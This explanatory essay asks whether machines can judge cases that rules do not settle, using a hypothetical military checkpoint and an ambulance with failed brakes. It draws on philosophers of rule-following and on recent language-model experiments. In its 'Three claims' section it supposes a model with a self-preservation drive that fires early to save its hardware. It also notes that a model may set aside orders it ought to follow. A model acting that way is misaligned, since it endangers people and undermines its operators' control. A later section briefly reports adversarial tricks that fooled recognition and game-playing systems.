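# Can machines exercise human judgment, and should they have human drives and randomness?

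## What is being asked

Much human work follows rules, but people regularly meet cases where the rules give no answer, or give one that nobody wants, and they settle those cases by judgment. Philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed since at least 1950 about whether a machine could do the same. The disagreement matters more in practice as armed forces consider handing parts of planning and fighting to software. It concerns motives as well as abilities. Humans evolved, they fear death, and many want children. Machines have a different origin, and writers on war have cited that difference both in favor of machines and against them.

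In an invented case, soldiers guard a checkpoint on the road to a camp, under a standing order to fire on any vehicle that passes the barrier without stopping. An ambulance with failed brakes comes down the hill. The driver is sounding the horn, and the ambulance will pass the barrier in a few seconds. The order's wording requires the guards to fire. But the commander issued the order to keep attackers with explosives away from the camp, and killing an ambulance crew would not serve that purpose.

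The guard does not know that the brakes have failed. He sees an ambulance that is not slowing down, hears a horn, and has to work out what they mean. The driver might be an attacker who stole the ambulance for an attack like this.

Suppose now that a machine controls the gun. The first question is about ability, and asks whether the machine can see that firing would not serve the purpose of the order. The second is about motives, and asks whether fear would help or harm the decision. A frightened guard may shoot early to save himself, but he may also watch the road more closely than someone with nothing at stake. The third is whether the response should be predictable. If everybody knows that the guards let ambulances through, ambulance drivers are safer, but so are attackers in stolen ambulances. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A machine might understand the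 order perfectly and feel no fear, and attackers could still exploit it because it always does the same thing.

### The terms

Following a rule means acting because the rule requires it. Conforming to a rule, which only means behaving as it describes, is much easier. As Yamada observes in *Rule Following* (2010), every action conforms to infinitely many rules, because whenever a condition is true, the agent has conformed to the rule "do this if that condition holds". A guard who fires in blind panic at a car that has run the barrier conforms to the standing order to fire without following it. Someone who follows a rule can also get it wrong, whereas a falling stone can't make a mistake about gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of a person who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2", for whom 12, 14, 16 is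 a correct continuation and 13, 19, 20 is a mistake.

The mathematician Alan Turing made a similar distinction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He separated "rules of conduct", which a person can consciously act on, such as "stop if you see red lights", from "laws of behaviour", such as the law that a man will squeak if you pinch him.

Judgment means deciding a case that the available rules do not settle, by working out which of its features matter and how much. Rules can fail to settle a case because they conflict. Turing's example is a faulty traffic light that shows red and green together. He remarked that stopping may seem safest but may well cause difficulty later. The checkpoint order is clear, but its text can conflict with its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments that separate text from purpose with a rule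 about footwear. Dirty boots violate both, clean bare feet violate neither, and brand-new shoes violate only the text. At the checkpoint, both text and purpose call for firing on a truck of explosives that rams the barrier, and neither calls for firing on a baker's van that stops. Only the text calls for firing on the ambulance, and only the purpose calls for firing on a car that stops as required while its driver lights a fuse.

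Interpretation means working out what a rule, a message or a piece of evidence means in the case at hand. The guard has to interpret the horn as well as the order. His commander could try to spare him this work by adding an exception for ambulances, then an exception to that exception for stolen ones, but the guard would have to interpret each addition too, which starts a well-known regress. If the additions ever ended, the guard's job would be codifiable, meaning that someone could write it down in full as rules that a person without judgment could apply correctly. Turing, who defended the possibility of thinking machines, agreed that nobody could write rules of conduct for every eventuality, even those arising from traffic lights.

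A drive is a lasting internal push towards some state, such as staying alive or having offspring, which makes some outcomes matter to the agent. An instrumental goal can look much the same from outside. A machine might protect itself only because it could not finish its task if it were wrecked, and it would then stop protecting itself as soon as the task no longer required it.

This report uses two terms for randomness because people object to one kind of variation and introduce another on purpose. Noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case, whether by different people or by one person at different times. For example, one guard might fire on an ambulance that another would have let pass. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions, with probabilities set deliberately so that an opponent cannot predict the choice. A commander uses a mixed strategy when he has guards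 draw lots so that each ambulance has a one-in-five chance of being searched.

### Three senses of "reason like humans"

Someone who claims that a machine reasons like a human may mean that it gives the same answers, that it reaches them by the same process, or that it acts from the same motives. Introductory courses cover answers and processes but not motives, although much of the argument about machines in war depends on motives. For example, *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of course notes from Simon Fraser University, sorts definitions of the field into four groups: systems that think like humans, think rationally, act like humans or act rationally.

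In Turing's test, the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with hidden players and tries to tell from their answers which is the machine and which is the human. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. He called this objection "a very strong one", but replied that it need not trouble anybody if a machine can still play the game well.

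A machine can match people's decisions in nearly every familiar case and still decide differently in a new one, which should trouble anyone who plans to rely on it in untried cases. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of AI that mirrors human reasoning, points out that several systems for learning human preferences assume that people add up weighted considerations, whereas many people in interviews turned out to use rules with thresholds. Two guards deciding whether to fire at approaching vehicles could differ in this way. One weighs speed and nearness in favour of firing against a horn and a red cross, and enough considerations against firing can outweigh any amount in favour. The other fires at whatever comes within twenty metres without slowing. They would agree about nearly every vehicle in a year, but could disagree about an ambulance that reaches nineteen metres without slowing, because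 only the first guard takes the horn and red cross into account.

Recent experiments give mixed evidence on whether machines and people use the same process. *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026) reports that details of how participants worked through a set of cognitive tasks reliably distinguished people from AI agents, even when the two performed comparably. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) studied inference to the best explanation, which the guard uses when he asks himself why the ambulance is not braking. It found that people and models matched in effort, but warns that such a match does not imply equivalence. Part of the difficulty is that "same process" has no single meaning. Two systems may both spend longer on harder problems, yet solve them quite differently.

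Whether a machine has human motives is a separate question from whether it reasons like a human. US Army scientists Thom Hawkins, Erin Zaroukian and Adrienne Raglin argue in an article for the Modern War Institute that human reasoning reflects the evolution of a particular kind of intelligence that people needed for survival in their environment and social situations. They add that language models pick up many human biases and habits of thought from their training text. If that is right, a model could reproduce a frightened guard's reasoning quite closely, but this would be poor evidence that the model was afraid.

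None of the three resemblances amounts to being right, either. Human guards shoot at the wrong vehicles too.

### Rule programs and language models

In the older approach, programmers wrote the rules themselves. Turing explained the digital computer by comparing it to a human clerk who works from a book of rules and "has no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The expert systems that the Modern War Institute article describes worked this way. Developers questioned a specialist and turned the answers into fixed decision points, and the system's conclusions were certain as long as the world matched the specialist's picture of it. A checkpoint program of this kind might have a single rule: if a vehicle has crossed the barrier and has not stopped, fire. It would fire on an ambulance that did this unless a programmer had already written an exception for ambulances.

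A large language model is a neural network, in effect a huge collection of adjustable numbers, which developers first train to predict text. The training software compares the model's prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) with the token that actually followed, then adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the prediction. Developers don't write individual rules for situations such as meeting an ambulance. They then train the model further to answer, reason and act, in part by using software that scores its outputs and adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring kinds of output more probable. Turing sketched this principle for a "child machine", in which a reward signal would make the events that led up to it more likely to recur. He noted that this doesn't presuppose any feelings on the machine's part.

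The finished model produces its text one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step. From all the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy example, a customer-service system has only four possible next tokens, each standing for an action. At a temperature of 1, the best option has a weight of exp(2.5), or about 12.18, out of a total of 19.13, which gives it a probability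 of 0.637.

| Temperature | Look up the order (score 2.5) | Escalate the case (1.35) | Ask for clarification (1.0) | Deny the request (−1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

Every row uses the same scores, but raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the chance of drawing the worst option from roughly one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. With refunds, this is a nuisance. If the options were to hold fire, give a warning, ask for orders or shoot, the person who set the temperature would have helped decide how often the gun fires on an ambulance that the model had scored as harmless.

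The name "temperature" comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics, according to *Words as Difference Makers* (2026), and the setting normally applies only when the model generates text, not during training. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (2024) gives the usual range as 0 to 2, where 0 means in practice that the software always takes the most probable token, so the randomness is optional. Hydari and Iqbal explain that software that always takes the top token will produce the same text every time if the model, the input and the numerical conditions are all fixed. The Modern War Institute article therefore goes too far when it concludes that a system built on probabilities cannot reason to a single answer. Even a sampled run will repeat exactly if the operator restarts the random-number generator from the same state, because the generator is a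 deterministic program. (Commercial services still vary for other reasons, such as changes in live data or in how the servers group their work.) Unlike a human guard, a machine at the barrier could be unpredictable to an attacker and still allow investigators to replay its choice afterwards.

The philosopher John Searle wrote in Scientific American (1990) that computers "merely manipulate formal symbols according to rules in the program". At the level of arithmetic, this is as true of a language model as of the one-line checkpoint program. But in the one-line program, the standing order is a rule the computer executes, while a language model receives the order as a sentence in its input. That sentence affects the scores of possible replies along with the rest of the input, including the report of a horn. The computer running the model can therefore carry out every multiplication exactly as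 its program requires and still print "hold fire". Turing's distinction applies here, because the guard's nerves always follow the laws of physics, but it does not follow that he must obey his orders.

So the fact that computers execute rules does not show that a language model is bound by any particular rule of conduct, or that it departs from such rules at the right moments. A model that can set aside an order for the sake of an ambulance can also set aside one it should have followed, and no line of code guarantees that it won't. This does not affect Searle's conclusion, which was about understanding. He argued that running a program is not enough to give symbols a meaning for whoever or whatever runs it, and that could be true however well the model handled the checkpoint.

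### Three claims

The debate involves three claims. The first is that machines cannot judge. The second is that they have none of the drives that evolution gave animals, such as the drives to survive and reproduce. The third is that this lack of drives is good in war or, according to the opposing camp, bad. The third claim assumes the second, so it must be reworded before it can be tested separately. The reworded claim is that a machine without drives would do better (or worse) in war than a machine with them.

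Each of these three claims could be true while the other two were false. The examples here use the version on which lacking drives is a good thing. Suppose first that every military machine runs the one-line program, plus a routine that treats staying undamaged as an end in itself, and that having something to lose makes any guard more careful. Machines would then be incapable of judgment, but they would have a drive, and removing it would make them worse. Suppose instead that the machine at the checkpoint is a language model that has no drives and recognises the runaway ambulance for what it is, and that every mistake there comes from a faulty camera. This machine can judge, and its lack of drives makes no difference. Finally, suppose that training has left a capable model with a tendency to preserve itself for its own sake, and that it fires early to save its hardware. It can judge and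 it has a drive, and a machine without that drive would have spared the crew.

Some writers nevertheless argue that the claims belong together. In *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*, the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell sets out the views of Smith, a late philosopher. Smith contrasted judgment with "reckoning", the calculating power that computers excel at, and defined judgment as dispassionate deliberation "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". He held that a system that judges must care about the difference between right and wrong, and he wrote of present computers that "nothing matters to them". On that definition, a machine to which nothing matters cannot judge, even if its decisions have good results. Pamuk (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the problem of judgment*, replies that Smith's conception is highly idealized. She argues that it may be a suitable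 standard for genuine intelligence but gives less guidance than he supposed on when and how to use AI.

Her reply is a good reason to begin from the thinner definition of judgment, which leaves open whether a machine must care about anything to weigh a case well. Even on Smith's terms, a machine's lack of drives may not mean that it lacks judgment. He required that something matter to the system, and survival is only one of the things that can matter. A guard who has accepted that he will probably die at the barrier may still care very much who is in the ambulance.

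## Why rules do not settle their own application

Smith's case against machine judgment assumed that judgment requires caring. An older argument reaches the same conclusion without that premise. It starts from the regress the guard faced when his commander added exceptions to the standing order. Applied to machines, the argument has five steps.

1. Applying a rule to a case takes either a further rule, about how to apply the original one, or something that is not a rule.
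2. Someone has to apply the further rule too, so a person who had only rules would never finish applying any of them.
3. People do apply rules, so they must have something that is not a rule. Call it judgment.
4. Computers have only rules.
5. Therefore computers cannot judge.

The argument's steps about people have a long history in philosophy. Its weakest part is the claim that computers have only rules, which is a claim about engineering.

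### Kant's physician and Wittgenstein's pupil

Immanuel Kant gave the regress its classic form in *The Analytic of Principles*, a part of his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He called understanding the faculty of rules, and judgment the faculty of telling whether a case falls under a given rule. He argued that logic cannot supply instructions for judgment, because those instructions would be further rules, and applying them would again take judgment. A physician, a judge or a ruler can therefore know the rules of his profession well enough to teach them and still misapply them. Kant thought such a man might lack "mother-wit", a natural talent that no school can supply, or might have had too little practice on real cases.

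Kant thought that judgment is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. He allowed that examples sharpen it, and called them the "go-cart of judgment", after the wheeled frame that held up toddlers learning to walk. His view helps critics of AI less than one might expect, because training a neural network consists largely of giving it examples. A critic can still reply that examples only develop a talent that the learner already has.

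Ludwig Wittgenstein found the same difficulty even in simple arithmetic. In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), a teacher trains a pupil to write out number series and tests him on numbers up to 1000. When the teacher then asks him to continue adding 2 past 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, but the pupil replies that he went on in the same way. He understands "add 2" as others would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Repeating the earlier examples does not correct him, because they fit both readings, and he might misunderstand a further instruction too. Wittgenstein compared him to a person who responds to a pointing hand by looking from the fingertip towards the wrist.

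This leads to a paradox. If every action fits some reading of a rule, it seems no rule can determine what to do. Wittgenstein answered that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, and that there is "a way of grasping a rule which is *not* an *interpretation*". He used "interpretation" only for replacing one wording of a rule with another, which is narrower than working out what the rule requires in a particular case. People follow a signpost because they were trained to react to it in a particular way, and because there is a regular custom of using signposts. Someone who has to justify how he follows a rule will eventually run out of reasons, and will then be inclined to say, "This is simply what I do."

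Wittgenstein agreed with Kant that further rules cannot end the regress, but he appealed to training and shared custom rather than to a talent, Kant's "mother-wit". He wrote that when he obeys a rule, he does so "blindly". The difference matters for machines because it is hard to know how to look for mother-wit in a computer, but we can ask what training it has had and whether it responds to signposts as we do.

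### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke sharpened the paradox in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57 and now has to work out 68 + 57. She answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different operation, "quus". Verheggen explains in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40* that quus gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are less than 57 and gives 5 otherwise.

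| Problem | Answer if the sign means plus | Answer if it means quus |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 30 | 50 | 50 |
| 56 and 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 56 and 57 | 113 | 5 |
| 68 and 57 | 125 | 5 |

All the problems she has answered before were like those in the top two rows, so her answers fit both operations. The sceptic says that if she wants to go on using the sign as she always has, she should answer 5. Kripke granted that this suggestion is crazy but asked what fact about her makes it false.

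She could appeal to a general instruction that she learned as a child, such as "put the two heaps together and count them", but the sceptic will then give "count" a strange meaning that agrees with the normal one for small heaps. She could appeal instead to her dispositions, meaning how she would respond to each problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three difficulties with this. Her dispositions are finite, because some numbers are too large for her brain to handle, while addition covers all numbers. Dispositions also include mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if his dispositions fixed what he meant, 28 would be correct. Finally, a disposition is a fact about what she will say, whereas the meaning of "plus" is supposed to bear on what she ought to say.

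Kripke also considered and rejected the idea that she contains a machine whose workings embody addition. A simple circuit shows why that doesn't help. If it stores each number in eight binary digits, it can hold nothing above 255. Given 200 and 100, it returns 44, because it drops the 256 that doesn't fit. We could say that the circuit is adding and made an error, or that it correctly performed a different operation, in which numbers restart from zero after 255. The wiring is the same under both descriptions, so an engineer would choose between them by asking what somebody built the circuit to do.

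According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke endorsed neither the sceptic's argument nor the solution he offered on Wittgenstein's behalf. In that solution, there is no inner fact of the kind the sceptic demands, but a community may still say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with its own often enough and his mistakes are not bizarre. Philosophers still disagree about whether this is coherent. Which side is right may not matter much for comparing people and machines, because the sceptic's challenge applies to both. If nothing in a person settles that she means plus, having a brain gives her no advantage over the circuit. A pocket calculator would also come close to meeting the community's standard if that standard required only agreement with its answers.

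### Aristotle and McDowell on conduct

Arithmetic has a rule that everybody can state, but Aristotle thought that conduct often does not. In the *Nicomachean Ethics* he described practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about how to act, as a grasp of particular situations as well as general truths. He argued that young people can become good at geometry but not wise, because it takes years of experience to know particulars. He also argued that because laws are written in general terms, even good ones will not fit some cases, and a fair judge should then correct the law by deciding as the legislator would have done had he been present. Aristotle compared such a decision to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone. The guard who spares the ambulance treats his order this way, and experimenters now test language models on the same conflict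 between a rule's text and its purpose.

In "Virtue and Reason" (1979), John McDowell drew on Aristotle and Wittgenstein to argue that ethics cannot be codified. However carefully a thoughtful person wrote down her view of how one should live, cases would turn up in which mechanically applying the code would strike her as wrong, even though her view had not changed. Many philosophers had assumed that, without such a code, a person who claimed to be acting consistently from case to case must be deceiving herself. McDowell blamed this assumption on a false picture of rules, in which understanding "add 2" puts the mind on rails that run through all the later numbers. Wittgenstein's pupil, who writes 1004 after 1000, shows that even arithmetic depends on people finding the same continuations natural. McDowell reasoned that if we trust arithmetic anyway, the absence of a code is no reason to distrust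 a kind person's sense of what kindness requires.

A defender of general principles could reply to McDowell that a code covering every case exists but is long. They could also point out that he offers no proof that new exceptions to any code will keep arising, only an appeal to experience that most of us share. The same disagreement arises over whether anyone could program the law of war into a weapon.

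The other objection is that a computer program might still judge well even if no list of principles is enough. Suppose a trained network did judge well. A clerk with no judgment could, in principle, carry out its billions of multiplications on paper and reach the same decisions. Good conduct would then be literally codifiable, because the clerk would be correctly applying written rules without judgment. But the rules would only describe how to multiply numbers, so nobody could learn from them how to behave. McDowell's argument is about principles that a person could understand and act on, so it does not show whether such a network could exist.

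### The premise about computers

Turing gave 6809430217 as a typical instruction in a machine of his day. It meant adding the number in position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and storing the result in position 4302, with the final 17 indicating which operation to perform. A part of the machine called the control carries out the instructions in order. Turing wrote that the control "is so constructed that this necessarily happens", so it does not look up a further instruction on how to obey each one.

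A computer has circuits as well as rules, and the regress of rules for applying rules ends at the circuits. Otherwise, computers could not do arithmetic. To add 68 and 57, a machine might use the rule "if the units are 8 and 7, write 5 and carry 1". If it had only rules, it would need another rule to establish that the digit in front of it was an 8, then another to apply that one, and it would never write the 5. Computers have been adding correctly since the 1940s, so the premise that they have only rules is false.

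Wittgenstein had identified a similar confusion in how people talk about machines. We use a machine, or a drawing of one, as a symbol for a certain movement, and then all its future movements seem to be in it from the start. We forget that the parts of a real machine can bend, break off or melt. Someone who says that a computer is nothing but rules is thinking of the written program, but the computer is a physical object whose behaviour depends on voltages.

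A follower of Wittgenstein might object that the circuits explain only what causes the machine's output. Wittgenstein said that we are trained to respond to a signpost, but added that this causal link does not tell us what going by the sign consists in, and that it also requires a custom. On this view, a calculator conforms to the rule of addition but does not follow it. Lupacchini (2026), in *Wittgenstein, Turing, and the Intelligence of Games*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark about Turing's machines: "These machines are humans who calculate." *Robots and Rule-following* (2004) credits Wittgenstein as the first to argue that no machine could be intelligent without the appropriate history.

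This is a serious position, but we can no longer use it to predict what machines will fail to do. Suppose that engineers train a model for years, with correction from human teachers, and then copy its numbers into a second computer. If following a rule requires a personal history, the original may follow the standing order while the new copy only conforms to it. But the two would make the same decision about every ambulance. The history might still matter for whether we should blame or trust a machine, or call it intelligent.

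Another defence is that circuits can end the regress in simple, codifiable work such as addition, but not in open-ended cases. That may be true, but the regress argument does not show it, because the argument was supposed to hold for rules of every kind. The critic now has to explain which feature of open-ended cases no circuit or training could handle.

Turing considered what he called the argument from informality of behaviour. It says that anyone who ran his whole life by a fixed set of rules of conduct would be a machine, that no such set of rules exists, and that men are therefore not machines. As Turing noted, this is a fallacy, like arguing that Rex is not a dog because all poodles are dogs and Rex is not a poodle. One can repair the logic by replacing rules of conduct with the laws of behaviour that govern a man's body, since a being without complete laws of behaviour would not be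 a machine. But nobody has shown that people lack such laws. We could find them only by scientific observation, and Turing could think of no circumstances in which we could say that we had searched enough to rule them out.

The fact that people are hard to predict is not evidence against such laws either. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to an untried number. The machine was completely lawful, but an observer who did not know the program would have found no rule in its replies.

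### Dreyfus on skill and relevance

In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation and then in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave a fuller account of what programs lack. He was criticizing the AI of the time, which relied on hand-written rules. He argued that human expertise depends mostly on an informal sense of the situation, which comes from our bodies, our purposes and our culture.

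*Mind over Machine* (1986), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, describes how people acquire a skill. A learner driver follows explicit rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. An experienced driver changes gear by the sound and feel of the engine, and may no longer know the speeds. The Dreyfus brothers held that the expert had stopped using the rules, whereas many researchers supposed that he still used them, but faster and without being aware of it. If the brothers were right, engineers who build an expert system by interviewing specialists will collect the rules of a competent beginner, because an expert who has to state his rules goes back to the ones he learned from.

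Even so, a machine may not need to do a task the way an expert does to do it well. Dreyfus had mocked the chess programs of the early 1960s, but he lost to a chess program in 1967. Thirty years later, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, largely by examining enormous numbers of positions, which no human player does. Dreyfus could fairly reply that chess is a special case, because its rules fix in advance everything that can matter. The weather outside never affects the best move. At a checkpoint, anything might affect whether the order applies, including rain if it is the reason an ambulance cannot stop.

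Programmers met this difficulty as the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. A program that reasons by logic about the checkpoint might contain the statement that raising the barrier opens the road. It cannot deduce from this alone that the gun is still loaded afterward, or that the ambulance is still white, so somebody has to add those statements too. With 20 possible actions and 100 facts to track, that could require 2,000 statements, nearly all of them stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to express that everything stays the same unless an action changes it.

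Philosophers use the name "frame problem" for a larger problem that those methods do not address: how to tell which of an action's countless consequences are worth considering. Daniel Dennett illustrated it in "Cognitive Wheels" (1984) with a robot whose spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the battery out on a wagon, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had this fact in its memory but did not infer that moving the wagon would also move the bomb. Its designers build a second robot that works out all the side effects of its possible actions. When the bomb explodes, this robot has just finished proving that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. A third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant, but the bomb explodes while it is still adding to a list of thousands of consequences to ignore.

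A rule for ignoring irrelevant facts has to be applied to each fact, which takes time, and it needs a standard of relevance, which varies with the situation. Here the regress is a practical problem for machines, because it limits what programmers can achieve by writing rules about rules. Dreyfus thought that people escape it because most irrelevant facts never occur to them. The guard, for example, hears the ambulance's horn and looks at its wheels without ever considering its paintwork.

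### Whether trained networks escape

Training leaves some features of a network's input with a large effect on the output and others with almost none, without giving the network a list of things to ignore. To this extent networks avoid the objection about writing rules, as Dreyfus himself said. In a 1988 essay, he and his brother treated networks as a real alternative to the programs he had attacked, one that deserved a chance to succeed or fail.

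Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus had a worry about neural networks that resembles the problem of quus. Any finite set of training examples fits many ways of generalising, and a network might pick one that no human being would. In the early 1990s the brothers told a story about an army project to recognise tanks in photographs of woodland. The network did well until the researchers tried new pictures. They then realised that the photographs with tanks had been taken on a day with different weather from the others, and that the network had learned to tell sunshine from cloud. The story may well be a legend, but it illustrates the mistake clearly. The Dreyfuses concluded that a network would generalise as we do only if it shared our sense of what counts as an appropriate response, and that this would require human-like needs, desires and emotions as well as a human-like body.

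Dreyfus died in 2017, before large language models came into wide use. These models are hard to reconcile with the strong form of his claim, because they have no bodies like ours yet handle many questions of relevance that defeated hand-written programs. If a current model is asked why an ambulance might approach a barrier without slowing, its answer will include failed brakes and a stolen vehicle but not the paintwork. This may be because people with bodies and needs wrote the training text, so it already reflects what matters to them. If so, Dreyfus was right that our sense of relevance comes from having bodies and needs, but wrong that a machine must acquire it in the same way.

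His worry about odd generalisation has better support. *Should Strategists Worry About the Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence?* (Carchidi, 2023) collects several cases. An image-recognition system classified an apple as an iPod because it had a label reading "iPod" on it. An amateur beat a very strong Go program by slowly building a large loop of stones while making distracting moves elsewhere on the board. Marines did somersaults and hid under cardboard boxes to get past a system that detects human movement. Camouflage fools human guards too, but a guard would probably have noticed an approaching box. These cases date from 2023 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often present systems fail, but they show that a network can match or surpass people on ordinary cases and still respond to features that no person would rely on.

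### The Chinese room

Searle's objection would stand even if a machine never made an odd mistake. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself in a closed room while people outside passed in slips of paper with Chinese characters on them. He knows no Chinese, but he uses a rule book in English to choose which characters to send back, going by their shapes alone. His replies are so good that the people outside take them for a native speaker's, yet he does not understand a word. He argued that a computer running the same program has nothing that he lacks in the room, so running the program does not give it understanding either.

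According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a larger system that includes the rule book and the paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese although he does not, just as a brain may understand a sentence that no single nerve cell understands. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still have no idea what the characters meant. Defenders of the reply say that a man who had memorised such a program would be running a second system in his head, and that his failure to notice any understanding shows only that *he* lacks it. Both sides rely on intuitions about a feat that no human being could perform, since the book would be far too large to memorise.

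According to the robot reply, shuffling characters is not enough, and the program must also be connected to the world. If the computer is put in a robot with cameras and limbs, its symbol for "ambulance" will have some regular connection with ambulances. Searle replied that the camera would only send more symbols into the room, and that he could be moving the robot's arm by following the book without knowing it. This is less convincing than his answer about the closed room, because many philosophers think that a symbol gets its meaning from such connections, whether or not the part of the system that handles it is aware of them. Searle did think that a machine could understand, since he held that the brain is one. In his view, the brain understands because of its particular biological powers, which running a program does not by itself reproduce.

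The Chinese room's answers are perfect, which is the feature of the thought experiment that matters most for the guard's gun. Writers on military affairs sometimes overlook this. Carchidi reports an argument by the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop, who draws on Searle to conclude that computation can never produce human understanding. Carchidi takes this to imply that AI systems will always be liable to stupid and potentially catastrophic mistakes, although he notes that Bishop's view is far from a consensus. But the Chinese room can't show that a system without understanding will make mistakes, because Searle stipulated that the room makes none. That conclusion needs a further premise, that nothing without understanding could answer so well for so long. The premise may be true, but it is a claim about performance, so people can test it by observing how systems perform.

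### Decisions that machines ought not to make

In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a patient's statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he allowed that artificial intelligence might be possible, but argued that we should never let computers make important decisions, because they would always lack human qualities such as compassion and wisdom. When John McCarthy asked what a judge knows that we could not tell a computer, Weizenbaum thought it obscene even to ask.

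Weizenbaum's claim does not depend on what computers are unable to do, so the replies to the regress and to Searle do not answer it. A court could have a program that reached the same verdicts as its best judge and still owe the defendant a hearing before another human being. But Weizenbaum's reason is harder to separate from ability than his conclusion is. If compassion matters because compassionate judges decide better, a machine that decided better without it would be a counterexample. If it matters because a person whose life is at stake is owed a decision by someone who can feel what that means, no improvement in the machine would meet that obligation.

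The second reading is closer to the spirit of his book. But if a machine at the barrier recognised runaway ambulances more reliably than frightened soldiers do, Weizenbaum would still have to say that a human being should hold the gun, even though the ambulance crew would be more likely to die.

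## What tests of machine reasoning and interpretation show

Weizenbaum's objection would apply however much machines improved, but several of the other arguments against machine judgment imply a prediction. If a system without mother-wit or a human body cannot tell when an order has stopped serving its purpose, it should give bad answers in cases like the runaway ambulance. In recent years lawyers, psychologists and computer scientists have put many such cases to language models, and human volunteers have often answered the same questions.

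### What would count as competence

One good answer is weak evidence of competence, because the question may have been in the model's training text. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) look for a pattern of answers. A competent system's answers should change when a relevant feature of the case changes and stay the same when an irrelevant one does, even in cases that were not in its training text. At the checkpoint, the answer should change if the ambulance becomes a truck full of explosives, but not if the ambulance is green or the question lists "fire" before "hold fire".

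Nunes and colleagues argue that resembling people is neither necessary nor sufficient for a machine to be competent, since people's answers sometimes depend on things, such as haste, that need not affect a machine.

### Text and purpose

Their experiments extend the ones with the rule about footwear. They use four rules, which ban dogs from a restaurant, vehicles from a park, shoes from an apartment and the shooting of wild animals. For each rule, they wrote four short stories in which somebody violates its text and purpose, only one of them, or neither. These are the restaurant stories:

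| What the person violates | Published story | New story |
|---|---|---|
| Text and purpose | Joe brings an unruly dog | Vicky brings a noisy dog |
| Text only | Derek, who is blind, brings a well-trained guide dog | Louis, who has a disability, brings a well-behaved service dog |
| Purpose only | Bill brings a naughty pet monkey | Paula brings a squawking parrot |
| Neither | Steve has dinner with colleagues | Josh has lunch with a friend |

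In the first of five experiments, 115 people and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the person in each story had broken the rule. Some rated sixteen stories that had long been on the internet, and others rated sixteen matching stories that the researchers wrote after the models' training data ended.

Text and purpose both affected the ratings of people and all four models, in the new stories as well as the published ones. The researchers had predicted that the two sets would produce the same ratings, but people gave slightly less weight to the text in the new stories, where violating it raised their ratings by 2.8 points, compared with 3.1 in the published ones. All four models shifted in the same direction. Nunes and colleagues conclude that the models had responded to a difference too subtle for the stories' writers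 to notice. They may be right, but the human shift was tiny and only just statistically significant, so the models' matching shift is weak evidence for that conclusion.

The new stories do rule out the possibility that the models were repeating memorised answers. But the models may still have drawn on similar cases in their training text, which must contain a great deal of discussion of them. A parrot is not very different from a monkey, and lawyers have argued about vehicles in the park since the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the example in 1958. Each story also states the rule's purpose outright, while a standing order often omits it and the guard has to work it out himself.

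The second experiment tested whether irrelevant changes would affect the results. The researchers used four newer, cheaper models, varied the wording of their general instructions, and in half the runs reversed the scale so that 1 meant "strongly agree". Text and purpose continued to influence the ratings throughout. When the researchers averaged the ratings for each kind of story, the median correlation between models and people was 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and it never fell below 0.77.

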